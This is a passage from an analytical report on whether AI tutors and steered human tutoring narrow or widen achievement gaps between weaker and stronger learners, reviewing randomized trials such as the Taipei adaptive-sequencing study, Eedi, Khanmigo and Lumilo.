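A rough calculation from the median figures suggests that, with the corrected spread, learners would differ by about three exercises because of learning rate, well below the nine due to starting knowledge. But learning rates differ much more in some sets of records. In one college language course, Lee and colleagues' estimates from short practice sequences alone implied that a fairly fast learner improved more than four times as quickly as a fairly slow one. So starting knowledge probably matters more in most of these courses,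 but the claim that learning rates hardly differ is no longer secure.

If learners learn at similar rates, raising the average conflicts less with narrowing the gap. An exercise adds about 0.09 to a learner's log odds of answering correctly, which raises Ana's chance by 2.2 percentage points from 55% and Ben's by 1.7 from 75%. Giving Ana the next exercise therefore raises the average more and also narrows the gap. But the gain is largest at 50% and shrinks below that. A learner with a 10% chance gains 0.8 points, so a school that wanted the highest average would still pass over the learners who know least.

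Similar learning rates also make it possible to estimate how much extra time closing the gap would take. At nine extra exercises per skill and a minute per exercise, Ana would need seven and a half more hours than Ben to bring 50 skills up to the same standard. Simpson and colleagues also conclude that students who start behind need more opportunities to practise than their classmates to catch up. The estimate assumes good conditions, because Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* notes that the learners in the original records were actively answering questions and getting immediate feedback. The writer Scott Young suggests that rates may diverge where teaching is worse.

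If Ana starts new topics weakly mostly because of gaps in earlier ones, she will need those hours more or less only once, and could keep up with Ben afterwards on the same amount of practice. If she also learns less from each exercise, she will need extra time on every new topic, and the gap will reopen whenever the two practise equally.

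## Randomized trials of who gains from AI tutors

Researchers run randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the tutor, because a tutor's records can't show how Ana and Ben would have done without it. To find out who gains more, they also have to estimate the tutor's effect separately for weaker and stronger learners, but many trials report only the average. This evidence can show whether helping everyone tends to narrow or widen gaps, but not how much a school should care about them.

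### How the Taipei tutor chose problems

The tutor in the Taipei trial had an explicit objective, and Chung and colleagues tested whether beginners gained more than others. For five months, students at ten high schools took the same Python course, with the same video lectures, problem bank and chatbot. The researchers randomized only how the software picked the next problem. Half the students followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard within each module, and an algorithm chose the difficulty for the other half. The main analysis covers 770 students.

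The algorithm tracks effort, which is the number of serious attempts a student would probably need to solve a standard problem. (A language model reads the student's submissions and leaves out those that only fix a typo or tidy the layout.) Effort starts high and falls with practice towards a floor that differs between students. After a problem of difficulty d, which runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the formula is

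new effort = floor + (old effort − floor) × e^(−τ(1.2 + d))

Here τ is the student's learning speed. Each problem removes part of the effort above the floor, and removes more if the student learns faster or the problem is harder.

Nobody knows a student's floor or speed in advance, so the algorithm starts with many possible combinations of the two, taken from earlier students. It sets the first weights partly from the student's work in earlier modules, including conversations with the chatbot. After each problem, it gives more weight to the combinations that best predicted how many attempts the student made.

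The algorithm then looks for the sequence with the best predicted result, measured by how well each problem's difficulty fits the student's current level, not by an exam score. A problem scores 1 point if the difficulty fits and a quarter of a point less for each level that it is too easy or too hard. Easy problems fit a student with more than 60% of the removable effort left, medium problems fit one with 40% to 60%, hard problems fit one with 20% to 40%, and very hard problems fit one with less than 20%. For each of the four difficulty levels, the algorithm simulates the next ten problems 50 times. It then sets a problem at the level with the highest average total.

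If the algorithm knew everything about a student with the slowest speed it allows (τ = 0.1), it would set five easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones before the first very hard one. A student with the fastest speed (τ = 0.5) would get one easy problem and one medium one, then go straight to very hard. (The course also required everyone to solve at least two problems at each of the three upper levels in every module.)

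Chung and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand after a pilot, based on the theory that people learn best from work slightly beyond what they can already do. The tutor therefore maximizes a proxy for learning, using a formula that doesn't favour beginners. A student whom the cut-offs suit badly may learn less than they would have from another sequence.

### Whether beginners gained more

Students took the final exam on paper, without AI. The average gain of 0.15 SD appeared mainly among students who had described themselves as beginners. But the estimates for beginners and for students with some skill in Python are both uncertain, so this difference could have arisen by chance even if the tutor helped both groups equally.

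An interaction test deals with this by estimating the difference between the two effects directly. In the supplement to the Taipei trial, the effect is 0.249 SD smaller for students with prior skill, with a 95% interval from about 0.51 smaller to 0.02 larger. If the tutor helped both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.066), which misses the usual 5% standard. At face value, experienced students scored 0.41 SD above comparable beginners with the fixed sequence and 0.17 SD above them with the adaptive one.

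The evidence about schools is weaker. The adaptive sequence raised scores by 0.173 SD in less selective schools and 0.039 SD in more selective ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328).

The average effect also depends on which students are included. Chung and colleagues left out 154 final-year students because delays limited the algorithm to about half of their shortened course. That is a sensible reason, but including them lowers the average effect to about 0.115 SD, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

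So a tutor built to do its best for each student separately appears to have narrowed a gap, and is unlikely to have widened one by much. But this finding concerns only the order of the problems. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether giving students a chatbot helps beginners more.

### Trials of other tutors

An American trial with a different kind of tutor shows a similar pattern. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,383 people, most of them aged 18 to 23, who answered questions like those on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Each spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or videos unrelated to the test. The AI tutors were general language models given brief instructions to maximize how much their one student learned, as measured by a later test. Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those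 who watched the videos, and about as much as those with a human tutor.

In mathematics, the AI tutors clearly beat the videos among students who started with 13 or fewer right answers out of 27, but the result was inconclusive among those who started with 18 or more. Northcutt and colleagues also found that the differences between AI tutors in mathematics depended on the combination of topic and starting score. A school that switched to another model might therefore change which students benefit, although the trial was too small to identify the best tutor for any one group.

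*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of trials in English secondary schools that looked at poverty. The trials tested Medly, an AI platform that gives practice and feedback on written science answers for the GCSE, the exam English pupils take at about 16. For four weeks, pupils spent about half an hour a week either on Medly or on revision of their own choice. Pupils who used Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

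The effect was 0.28 SD for disadvantaged pupils and 0.35 SD for the rest, but the difference between the groups is uncertain. The interaction estimate was 0.57 marks, with a 95% interval from −2.25 to 3.39. The average effect was 2.56 marks, so either group could have gained far more than the other. Nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the control group than out of the Medly group. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether poorer pupils gained more. Harrison and colleagues didn't compare pupils by prior attainment.

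The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 SD compared with pupils outside the programme. Pupils at every starting level benefited, but those who had done better before gained more, and so did girls. The programme combined the chatbot with extra hours and teachers who guided the sessions, so the chatbot may not be what favoured the stronger pupils.

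Middling learners can also gain more than both the weakest and the strongest. In a March 2026 draft of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes report that access to AI raised undergraduates' test scores on a new topic by 0.25 SD, mostly because middling students did better. If that pattern is real, AI access moves middling students closer to the strongest and further from the weakest, and a single measure of "the gap" would miss one of those changes.

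### Trials that report an average or study only weak pupils

Several other trials give better evidence on whether AI tutors work than on which learners they help most. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a mathematics unit wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat drafted by Google's LearnLM model, with a human tutor checking every message. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts unchanged or almost unchanged.

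Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after supervised AI tutoring, 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a hint. The interval for the 5.5-point lead over human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the lead may not be real. The main results aren't split by prior attainment. But a wrong answer starts a chat, so the platform allocates more tutoring to pupils who make more mistakes. This favours weaker pupils, whether or not each chat helps them more than it helps others.

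*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khan Academy's chatbot, Khanmigo, that included only pupils who were behind. The trial took place during daily remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. The researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the others continued their usual remedial lessons. Scores rose by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. Earlier estimates for the same practice without a chatbot are similar, so Khanmigo may have added little.

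This trial can't compare weak pupils with strong ones, but it suggests another way to narrow the gap between them, which is to give the tutor only to pupils who are behind. Any benefit then brings them closer to their classmates, provided the classmates aren't getting something better at the same time. How differently the tutor affects weak and strong pupils matters much less when only the weak ones receive it.

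In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested what an AI tutor adds by giving more than 6,000 middle-school pupils the same practice platform with or without one. Some pupils also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. A week later, pupils under that rule who had the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first skill they had practised, a result on the edge of statistical significance. They did no better on a skill they hadn't practised. The headline results cover all pupils together.

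Some results are negative. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In one, the university gave an AI assistant to the classes of 15 professors, chosen at random from 30, and the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. In the other, Arizona middle-school pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. That study wasn't randomized, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Neither study's main result is split by prior attainment.

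Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a precedent for the Maryland result, a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better at practice but worse on a later exam without it. A version that withheld answers avoided the harm but didn't clearly raise scores. An average effect near zero can hide gains for some students and losses for others, so reporting results by prior attainment matters more when a tool's average results are disappointing.

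| Trial | Learners | Compared with | Average effect | Weaker or poorer learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 770 high-school students | Fixed problem sequence | 0.15 SD | Beginners 0.215 SD, others 0.008 SD; interaction p = 0.066 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 adults | Unrelated videos | 6.15 percentage points | In mathematics, clear gains for low starters, inconclusive for the highest |
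| Harrison and colleagues | 644 secondary pupils | Pupils' own revision | 0.33 SD | Disadvantaged 0.28 SD, others 0.35 SD; difference unclear |
| De Simone and colleagues | Nigerian secondary pupils | No programme | 0.23 SD in English | Higher starters gained more |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | No AI | 0.25 SD | Middling students gained most |
| LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi | 165 secondary pupils | Human tutors | 5.5 percentage points, uncertain | Not in the main results |
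| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 schools | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | All were behind |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 middle-school pupils | Same platform without AI | About 3 percentage points on practised material, with the three-in-a-row rule | Not in the headline results |
| Maryland trial in Barshay | Classes of 30 professors | Same courses without AI | Lower grades | Not in the headline results |

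The effect sizes in the table aren't comparable. A test written to match four weeks of revision detects gains that a general mathematics test would miss, and it is easier to outperform unrelated videos than a human tutor. No result in the last column firmly shows, through a formal statistical test, that weaker learners gained more. Most of these trials were designed to detect an average effect, and detecting differences between groups requires far larger samples.

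### The older record

Evidence from before language models suggested that low achievers gained less from tutoring software. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) combined studies of rule-based mathematics tutors in schools and found an average effect between 0.01 and 0.09 SD, with larger effects for pupils in general than for low achievers. This comparison is mostly between studies, so it may partly reflect differences in the schools, software or tests. But it is one reason people worried that tutoring software would widen achievement gaps.

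ASSISTments, a free homework platform, is a counterexample. It shows pupils immediately whether an answer is right and sends teachers a report on the class. In a trial with 2,850 seventh-graders in Maine, Roschelle and colleagues (2016) found that it raised mathematics scores and pupils with low prior attainment gained most. The pandemic disrupted a replication in North Carolina, which found a smaller average effect. Teachers in the Maine trial received training and could change their lessons after seeing the reports, so some of the benefit for weaker pupils may have come from their teachers.

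In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested Mindspark, software that adapts to each pupil's level, at after-school centres in Delhi. A lottery decided who could attend free. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics than losers, and weak and strong pupils had gained similar amounts from the programme. But the weakest pupils outside it had learned almost nothing, because ordinary lessons were far above their level, so weak pupils gained much more relative to what they would otherwise have learned.

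This can happen without narrowing the gap. Suppose Ana, at 40, would normally gain 1 point in a year and Ben, at 70, would gain 10. A programme adds 8 points for each of them. Ana learns nine times as much as she would have, and Ben less than twice as much. The gap still grows from 30 points to 39, as it would have without the programme. Someone who gives priority to Ana has a strong reason to welcome this result, but someone who cares only about the gap has no reason to.

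Evidence on adaptive problem selection is limited. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons, 12 of which found no significant effect. They note a benefit limited to learners with little knowledge in only one, from a study of 77 undergraduates learning logic.

### What may decide who gains more

A tutor's effect depends on what learners would have had instead. The weakest pupils would have learned very little without Mindspark, so almost any suitable practice was an improvement. Chung and colleagues similarly suggest that in Taipei, fixed sequences suit the middle of the class and can't adjust to faster or slower learners. That explains why adaptation might help both groups, but not why only beginners seemed to benefit.

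Other details from Taipei make this harder to explain. In the researchers' simulations, the fixed sequence of 15 problems began with nine easy ones. If the sequence in the course was similar, experienced students wasted the most time on it and should have gained a lot from skipping ahead. The adaptive group did get harder problems on average. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help students who already knew some Python and not those who didn't, but that analysis included only 28 students.

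Ceiling effects can make a tutor look more equalizing than it is. On a 20-question test, Ben, who already gets 18 right, can gain at most two points however much he learns, while Ana, who gets eight right, can gain 12. Northcutt and colleagues excluded students who scored above 24 out of 27 at the start, but those who started at 24 could still gain only three points. The problem is probably small in the English science trials, where even the Medly group averaged less than half marks. A school can check for a ceiling effect by giving Ben a harder test.

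A tutor that waits for questions may favour learners who know what to ask. Oreopoulos and Low found that almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have since acknowledged that students often struggled to put their questions into words, and in 2026 they redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts by itself during practice.

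The Taipei tutor depended less on students asking questions, because its algorithm chose suitable problems even for those who never opened the chat. On the British platform, a wrong answer was enough to start a conversation. This may help explain why beginners did well in Taipei while stronger pupils gained most from a general chatbot in Nigeria, but the two programmes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. A direct test would randomly vary whether the pupil or the software initiates help, then compare the gains of weak and strong pupils.

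Engagement may matter more than any of these. Students in both Taipei groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive sequence spent longer on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, that extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. Effort wasn't randomly assigned, so something else, such as motivation, could explain both the effort and the scores. If the analysis is right, though, students had to spend more of their own time to get the higher scores.

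The Taipei students also had unusual reasons to persist. They had signed up for the course, they had to solve each problem before seeing the next, and those who passed earned a certificate they could use in college applications. Pupils in a compulsory remedial session have less reason to keep going. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students learn less from each hour of practice on Khan Academy. If they also give up sooner, as struggling ALEKS users did under the stricter stopping rule, the algorithm could widen the gap in an ordinary classroom, even though it seemed to narrow one in Taipei.

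## Field studies of steering human help to particular learners

A school that gives every pupil the same software can still influence who gains most by choosing which pupils its human tutors help. Ana and Ben's shared tutor faced the same choice, but here the software keeps teaching the pupils the tutor isn't helping. Several field studies have tested ways of dividing tutors' or teachers' time, or measured which pupils gain from it.

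### Visits for the lower half, help on request for the rest

The most direct evidence comes from a middle school where Gurung and colleagues directed more of the tutors' time to pupils below their grade's median. All the pupils practised on IXL without tutors in the autumn of 2024. In the spring, university students tutored them by video twice a week. Tutors went to each pupil below the median for about seven and a half minutes per session, while pupils at or above it had to ask for help and got one to three minutes. For 40 pupils, half on each side of the median, this arrangement takes seven tutors, five of them for the lower half. Providing one tutor for every four pupils would take ten.

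The study included 635 pupils, of whom 557 had a score from the previous year's state test. The main outcome was growth on MAP, a standardized test that pupils took in September, December and April. Gurung and colleagues divided each pupil's growth by the national norm for the grade and period, so 1 means typical growth. From December to April the norm is only 3 or 4 points, while scores within a grade have a standard deviation of 13 to 18, so a pupil can double the norm by gaining a few extra points.

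The two halves differed before any tutor arrived, so simply comparing them would be misleading. Gurung and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-discontinuities. Suppose the median is 1,000 and two pupils scored 998 and 1,002. They are practically equal in mathematics, but tutors visit the first, while the second has to ask for help. If April scores jump at the median, the kind of help is a likely cause. Something else might also change there, for example if the school puts the two halves in different classes, so the method subtracts any jump that already existed in December. The remaining jump is the effect of visits compared with help on request, but only for pupils close to the median.

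They also compared each group's spring growth with its autumn growth. The table gives growth as a multiple of the national norm, calculated from their estimates.

| Pupils | Help in spring | Autumn growth | Spring growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the median | Visits | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| Just above the median | On request | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Whole lower half | Visits | 1.13 | 1.79 |
| Whole upper half | On request | 1.66 | 1.54 |

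Among the 287 pupils near the median, average growth was higher in spring than in autumn by 0.61 of the norm (p = .003). Gurung and colleagues report this as a 61% improvement, but the increase was a little under half of the autumn rate. Across all pupils, growth rose by 0.26 of the norm, which could more easily be due to chance (p = .086).

Nobody used the software without tutors in the spring, so the study can't separate the tutors' effect from anything else that changed at the school after December. Average scores rose by 13 points in grade 5 and 7 points in grade 8, but by only 3 points each in grades 6 and 7, where the norms are 4 and 3 points respectively. If the tutors caused the improvement, they seem to have done little for those two grades.

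### Whether the gap narrowed

Gurung and colleagues conclude that visits helped narrow the achievement gap. Near the median, growth rose more for pupils whom tutors visited than for the others, by 0.75 of the norm (p = .065, which implies a 95% interval from roughly zero to 1.5). Across all pupils, the difference was 0.78 and statistically significant (p = .010).

But these figures compare changes in growth, and the gap depends on growth over the whole year. The grade 6 norm is 6 points of growth in the autumn and 4 in the spring. At the rates in the table, the lower half fell about 3 points further behind in the autumn and made up about 1 point in the spring. The gap probably stopped growing when the tutors arrived, and may have shrunk a little. But it was still wider in April than in September.

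Even the spring improvement may be exaggerated, because the December test ends the autumn period and begins the spring one. If the lower half happened to do badly on it, their autumn growth would look too small and their spring growth too large.

At the median, pupils who got visits grew less than those who had to ask, by 0.33 of the norm, but the difference was not significant (p = .579, with an implied interval from about 1.5 less to 0.8 more). Gurung and colleagues take this as a sign that the median is a suitable place to divide the pupils, but the interval is so wide that the best dividing line could be somewhere else.

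The researchers suggest that visits helped pupils more the further they were below the median. They estimate that the advantage of visits grows by 1.61 of the norm for each standard deviation below the median, but this is not significant either (p = .247), and the interval runs from about −1.1 to 4.3. No pupil far below the median had to rely on asking for help, so the researchers had to estimate how such a pupil would have done by extending the trend from pupils above the median.

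Within the software, the gap between pupils who got visits and the others grew. Near the median, pupils who got visits became proficient in about 16 skills during ten weeks of autumn and 21 during ten weeks of spring, while the others went from 18 to 25. (Gurung and colleagues write that the gap widened by 3.69 skills, but in their table 3.69 is the size of the spring gap, up from 2.17 in autumn.) The widening near the median could be due to chance, but across all pupils the gap grew from 3.1 skills to 5.6, a statistically significant increase.

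Both groups added about the same amount of practice time, so the lower half didn't fall behind by practising less. Tutors may have slowed pupils down to explain things, which could help on a general test without producing more finished skills. The stronger pupils may also have got more out of each extra hour. A school would conclude that the policy had widened the gap if it used IXL's own records, but that it had narrowed the gap if it used MAP growth in the spring. The evidence that visits favour weaker pupils is therefore suggestive, and the claim that the gap narrowed is stronger than the figures support.

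### Equal minutes for everyone

The idea of concentrating on the lower half came partly from an earlier study in which tutors divided their time equally. *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 360 seventh-graders who practised mathematics on i-Ready, another adaptive program. On Mondays, each tutor helped four pupils in turn, for five to eight minutes each. The researchers compared the tutored pupils with about 320 similar pupils who had used i-Ready without tutors the previous year.

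Pupils with tutors were 0.36 grade levels further on in the software by the end of the year, but their state test scores were no better overall (−0.04 SD, p = .66). The estimated effect on scores was 0.15 SD more favourable for each standard deviation lower a pupil's prior attainment was (p = .03).

The 2026 paper describes this as an additional gain of 0.15 SD for pupils one standard deviation below the mean, on top of the effect on an average pupil, estimated at −0.06 SD in the same model. The net effect is a gain of about 0.09 SD for a pupil one standard deviation below the mean and a loss of about 0.21 SD for a pupil one standard deviation above it. Equal minutes thus seem to have narrowed the gap without raising the average, because gains at the bottom came with losses at the top.

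It isn't clear that tutoring caused those losses. The two groups were in seventh grade in different years, with three teachers in the first year and four in the second. The pattern was also weaker and not significant before the researchers adjusted for practice time. If the losses were real, tutors may have interrupted pupils who were working well alone. In that case, leaving Ben alone until he asks for help would be better for both children, because he would keep his concentration and Ana would get the time the tutor would have spent with him.

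### Telling teachers who is stuck

Software can be a better guide than last year's test scores to which pupils need a teacher's help today, because it records each pupil's mistakes as they happen. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that shows a teacher symbols above pupils' heads. For example, a red question mark means that a pupil is unlikely to master a skill without help from a person. The teacher can also call up examples of that pupil's recent errors.

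They tested the glasses with eight teachers in 18 middle-school classes. Pupils practised solving equations on an adaptive tutor for two lessons, with a test before and after. They randomly assigned each class to have its teacher wear the full glasses, a version that showed only pupils' screens, or no glasses. The analysis covers 286 pupils.

Classes learned most when the teacher had the full version of the glasses. Those teachers spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test, and these pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other classes. High scorers did about as well as those in the other classes, even though they got a smaller share of the teacher's attention. Without the alerts, pupils who started ahead tended to gain more than their classmates, and the alerts weakened that tendency.

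This is the clearest case in which steering help both raised the average and narrowed the gap. Visits averaged about 24 seconds, and many consisted of a question or a word of encouragement. Even a visit that short can teach a lot to a pupil who has been repeating the same error for ten minutes, but it is of little use to one who is solving equations correctly.

The experiment lasted only two lessons, though. The glasses also showed teachers both whom to visit and what the pupil had got wrong, so part of the gain may come from better help rather than better allocation. The decision was still left to the teacher. One alert suggested that a seventh-grader was off task, which the teacher thought was out of character. The pupil turned out to be upset about a break-up, and the teacher offered the day off from mathematics, which an allocation rule based only on points would not have justified.

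### Alternating tutors and software

Another way for a tutor to teach more students is to have software take over every other day. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of this in Chicago and New York high schools. Each tutor sat with four ninth-graders for a 50-minute period. Two worked with the tutor while the other two practised on the ALEKS software, and the pairs swapped the next day.

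In the first year, pupils who took part in the alternating programme scored 0.23 SD higher in mathematics than they would have without it. In an earlier trial of the same organization's daily tutoring, with two pupils per tutor, the gain was 0.28 SD. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it is proportionally smaller than the saving. Daily tutoring cost about $3,500 a pupil and the alternating version about $2,200. A school with $350,000 could therefore tutor 100 pupils daily, for a combined gain of 28 SD, or 159 pupils on alternate days, for about 37 SD.

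Diminishing returns would predict this, but pupils used the ALEKS software on the days between tutoring sessions. Bhatt and colleagues found larger effects where pupils used ALEKS more, which suggests that tutoring every other day without the software would have worked less well.

The programme gave every pupil the same share of a tutor's time. When Bhatt and colleagues divided the pupils into quarters by earlier test scores, the effect was between 0.22 and 0.24 SD in each quarter. Within this group, a school could have offered its places to weaker pupils first and narrowed the gap without lowering the average gain. But the trial left out pupils who had failed three-quarters or more of their classes or missed over 60% of school days, and some schools left out high achievers, so it can't show whether the same holds for the weakest and strongest pupils.

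Students also tend to receive less tutoring time than planned when programmes grow. The University of Chicago Education Lab's *PLI Interim Report* (2025), which covers a much larger set of tutoring trials, found positive effects for many kinds of tutoring, but students received far less of it than they would need for the full benefit. Allotting Ana eight minutes a session does her little good if half the sessions don't take place.

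### Tutors who wait for a request

On Eedi, the British mathematics platform that tested Google's LearnLM, pupils could open a text chat with a human tutor at any time. Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 5,000 of these chats, typically about four minutes long, to estimate their effects in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*. Pupils tend to ask for help when they are struggling, so simply comparing those who asked with those who didn't would make tutoring look harmful. The researchers compared pupils who asked with pupils who had never used a tutor but had tried the same problems and seemed to know about as much. They used a neural network to estimate what each pupil knew at that moment from the full record of earlier answers.

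A chat raised a pupil's chance of getting the next problem right by 4.0 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 5.5) and the chance of getting the first problem on the next skill right by 2.7 points. The next-problem effect was 1.87 points larger for each standard deviation lower a pupil's estimated knowledge was. If the average effect applies to a pupil of average knowledge, a chat raises the chance by about 5.9 points for a pupil one standard deviation below average and 2.1 points for a pupil one standard deviation above. The extra benefit for weaker pupils was slightly smaller among those from low-income families.

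These estimates of marginal gain favour giving the next chat to the weaker pupil, even if the school cares only about the average. Some of the difference may be a ceiling effect. The outcome also covers only the next few answers, and a tutor may improve those without producing lasting knowledge.

The comparison depends on the records capturing everything that matters about who asks. As a check, Vanacore and colleagues compared pupils on a problem from before the chat, which the tutor couldn't have affected. Pupils who were about to ask were already doing slightly worse than their matches, so the true benefit may be larger than 4 points. With a broader comparison group, the estimated benefit was 2.2 points.

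Fewer than half of the 2,585 pupils ever opened a chat, so the study can't show how tutoring would affect the rest. Pupils who had used the tutors more often in the past gained more from each chat. They may have learned how to ask for help, or they may have been more motivated from the start. If asking is a skill, tutors who wait for requests will keep missing some of the pupils who would gain most, so tutors have a reason to visit pupils who haven't asked.

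### When helping weaker learners also raises the average

Moving a few minutes of help from Ben to Ana raises the average when she learns more from them than he loses. Ben's loss depends on what he does without the tutor. If his software keeps him learning at nearly the same rate, as it seems to have done for high scorers in the Lumilo classes, he loses little. Ana's gain depends on whether she is stuck on something a person can fix quickly. Both conditions seem to hold often when visits are short and the tutor knows who is stuck. When they do, a school should send the tutor to Ana whether it wants the highest average or the smallest gap.

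Human help can also fail to raise anyone's scores. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which elementary pupils used an AI reading tutor alone or with a person who encouraged them but didn't teach. The helpers increased weekly use by about one minute in one district and four in the other, far short of the provider's recommended 30 minutes a week, and reading scores didn't improve. If Ana hardly uses her software, a visitor who only encourages her to practice probably won't help her much.

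The two goals are most likely to conflict over pupils who are very far behind. Gurung and colleagues think the bottom tenth may need a tutor shared among fewer than four pupils. Such a pupil might need half an hour on an earlier topic before today's lesson makes sense, and in that time the tutor could make more than 60 visits as short as those in the Lumilo study. A school might choose the short visits if it wanted the highest average, or the half-hour if it gave priority to the worst-off.

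None of these studies found the point at which giving weaker pupils more tutoring time starts to lower the average gain, because none randomly varied how many minutes similar pupils received. The middle-school study also didn't compare its rule with an equal division of the same tutors' time, which would have given every pupil about five minutes. A school with enough pupils could do both by randomly assigning pupils with similar scores to five, ten or fifteen minutes a session. If weaker pupils gained more from their third five minutes than stronger pupils did from their first, the school could keep moving time towards the weaker pupils without lowering the average.

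## Usage records and the effects of pass-mark targets

Schools often give every pupil a login to the same tutoring software and let pupils and teachers decide how much to use it. Ben may then get much more practice than Ana, even though nobody decided that he should. A school that sets a pass mark as its target can also favour some pupils without meaning to. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from records of what pupils and teachers did, without random assignment. These records are better evidence of who got the effort than of what it achieved.

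### The 5 percent problem

*The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024) examines the gains reported for popular mathematics programs. Studies found effects of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Each figure covers only pupils who used the program as recommended, which for Khan Academy means at least 30 minutes a week. In the Khan Academy study, 4.7% of pupils did so, and Holt writes that the share is similarly low for the other products. If the 4.7% gained 0.26 SD and the other pupils gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.012 SD.

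The software may not have caused even the heavy users' gains. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils. A hundred are keen on mathematics and will gain 12 points this year with or without the software, and the other 900 will gain 6. The district buys a program that teaches nothing. Forty of the keen pupils and ten of the others use it for 30 minutes a week. Those 50 gain 10.8 points on average, while the other 950 gain 6.4. The program would appear to add 4.4 points, but the whole difference comes from who chose to use it.

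Researchers call this selection bias. They often try to remove it by comparing pupils with similar earlier scores, but a keen pupil and an indifferent one can start the year with the same score. Khan Academy (2023) acknowledged that its results for 2020–21 gave "only weak causal evidence", although it had accounted for earlier achievement and reading ability. The bias can also understate the benefit of help, as it did on Eedi, where pupils asked for a tutor when they were struggling.

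*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger method on three years of records from more than 200,000 Khan Academy users. Yamkovenko explains the method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. The researchers replace each student's practice time with the average for the rest of the class, so the student's own keenness doesn't affect the measure. They then check whether scores rise in years when the same teacher's classes practise more. Classes that practised more mathematics did not also improve in reading, as they might have if their teachers had simply become better overall.

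By this method, 6.6 hours of practice a year raised mathematics scores by 0.031 SD. The projected effect of 30 minutes a week was 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 in the earlier study. The estimate could still be too high if schools tended to bring in more software and better mathematics teaching in the same year. (Yamkovenko and one other co-author work for Khan Academy.)

Higher-achieving pupils benefited most, partly because they practised longer and got through more skills. But in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), co-author Emma Brunskill says stronger and weaker pupils benefited more equally when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of time spent. She therefore advises teachers to track pupils' progress through the skills rather than their practice time.

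### Who uses optional help

Selection bias doesn't affect a simple count of who logs on. The clearest count by prior attainment comes from *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025), which covers a school system that offered free online tutoring on demand. Only 19% of students ever used it. Among students who had failed a class the term before, 12% did, about half the rate for students who were passing (The Hechinger Report, *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*). Use hardly differed by race, home language or eligibility for subsidized meals, so the gap between struggling and successful students in this system could grow even if richer and poorer students used the tutoring at similar rates.

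Other systems have different usage patterns. Holt cites a 2022 study of the mathematics program Zearn in Washington, DC, which found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. The Khan Academy study that Holt discusses found no particular pattern across groups.

Records of tutors built on language models are mixed too. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), about 48% of physics students used an AI feedback system. Among users, those in the bottom third on an earlier test made 4.4 requests each, compared with 9.0 in the middle third and 6.3 in the top third. Numbers varied widely within each third, so the ranking is uncertain, but the weakest students don't seem to have made up for their difficulties by requesting more feedback. Only one of the two versions tested raised scores significantly, and only among the top third.

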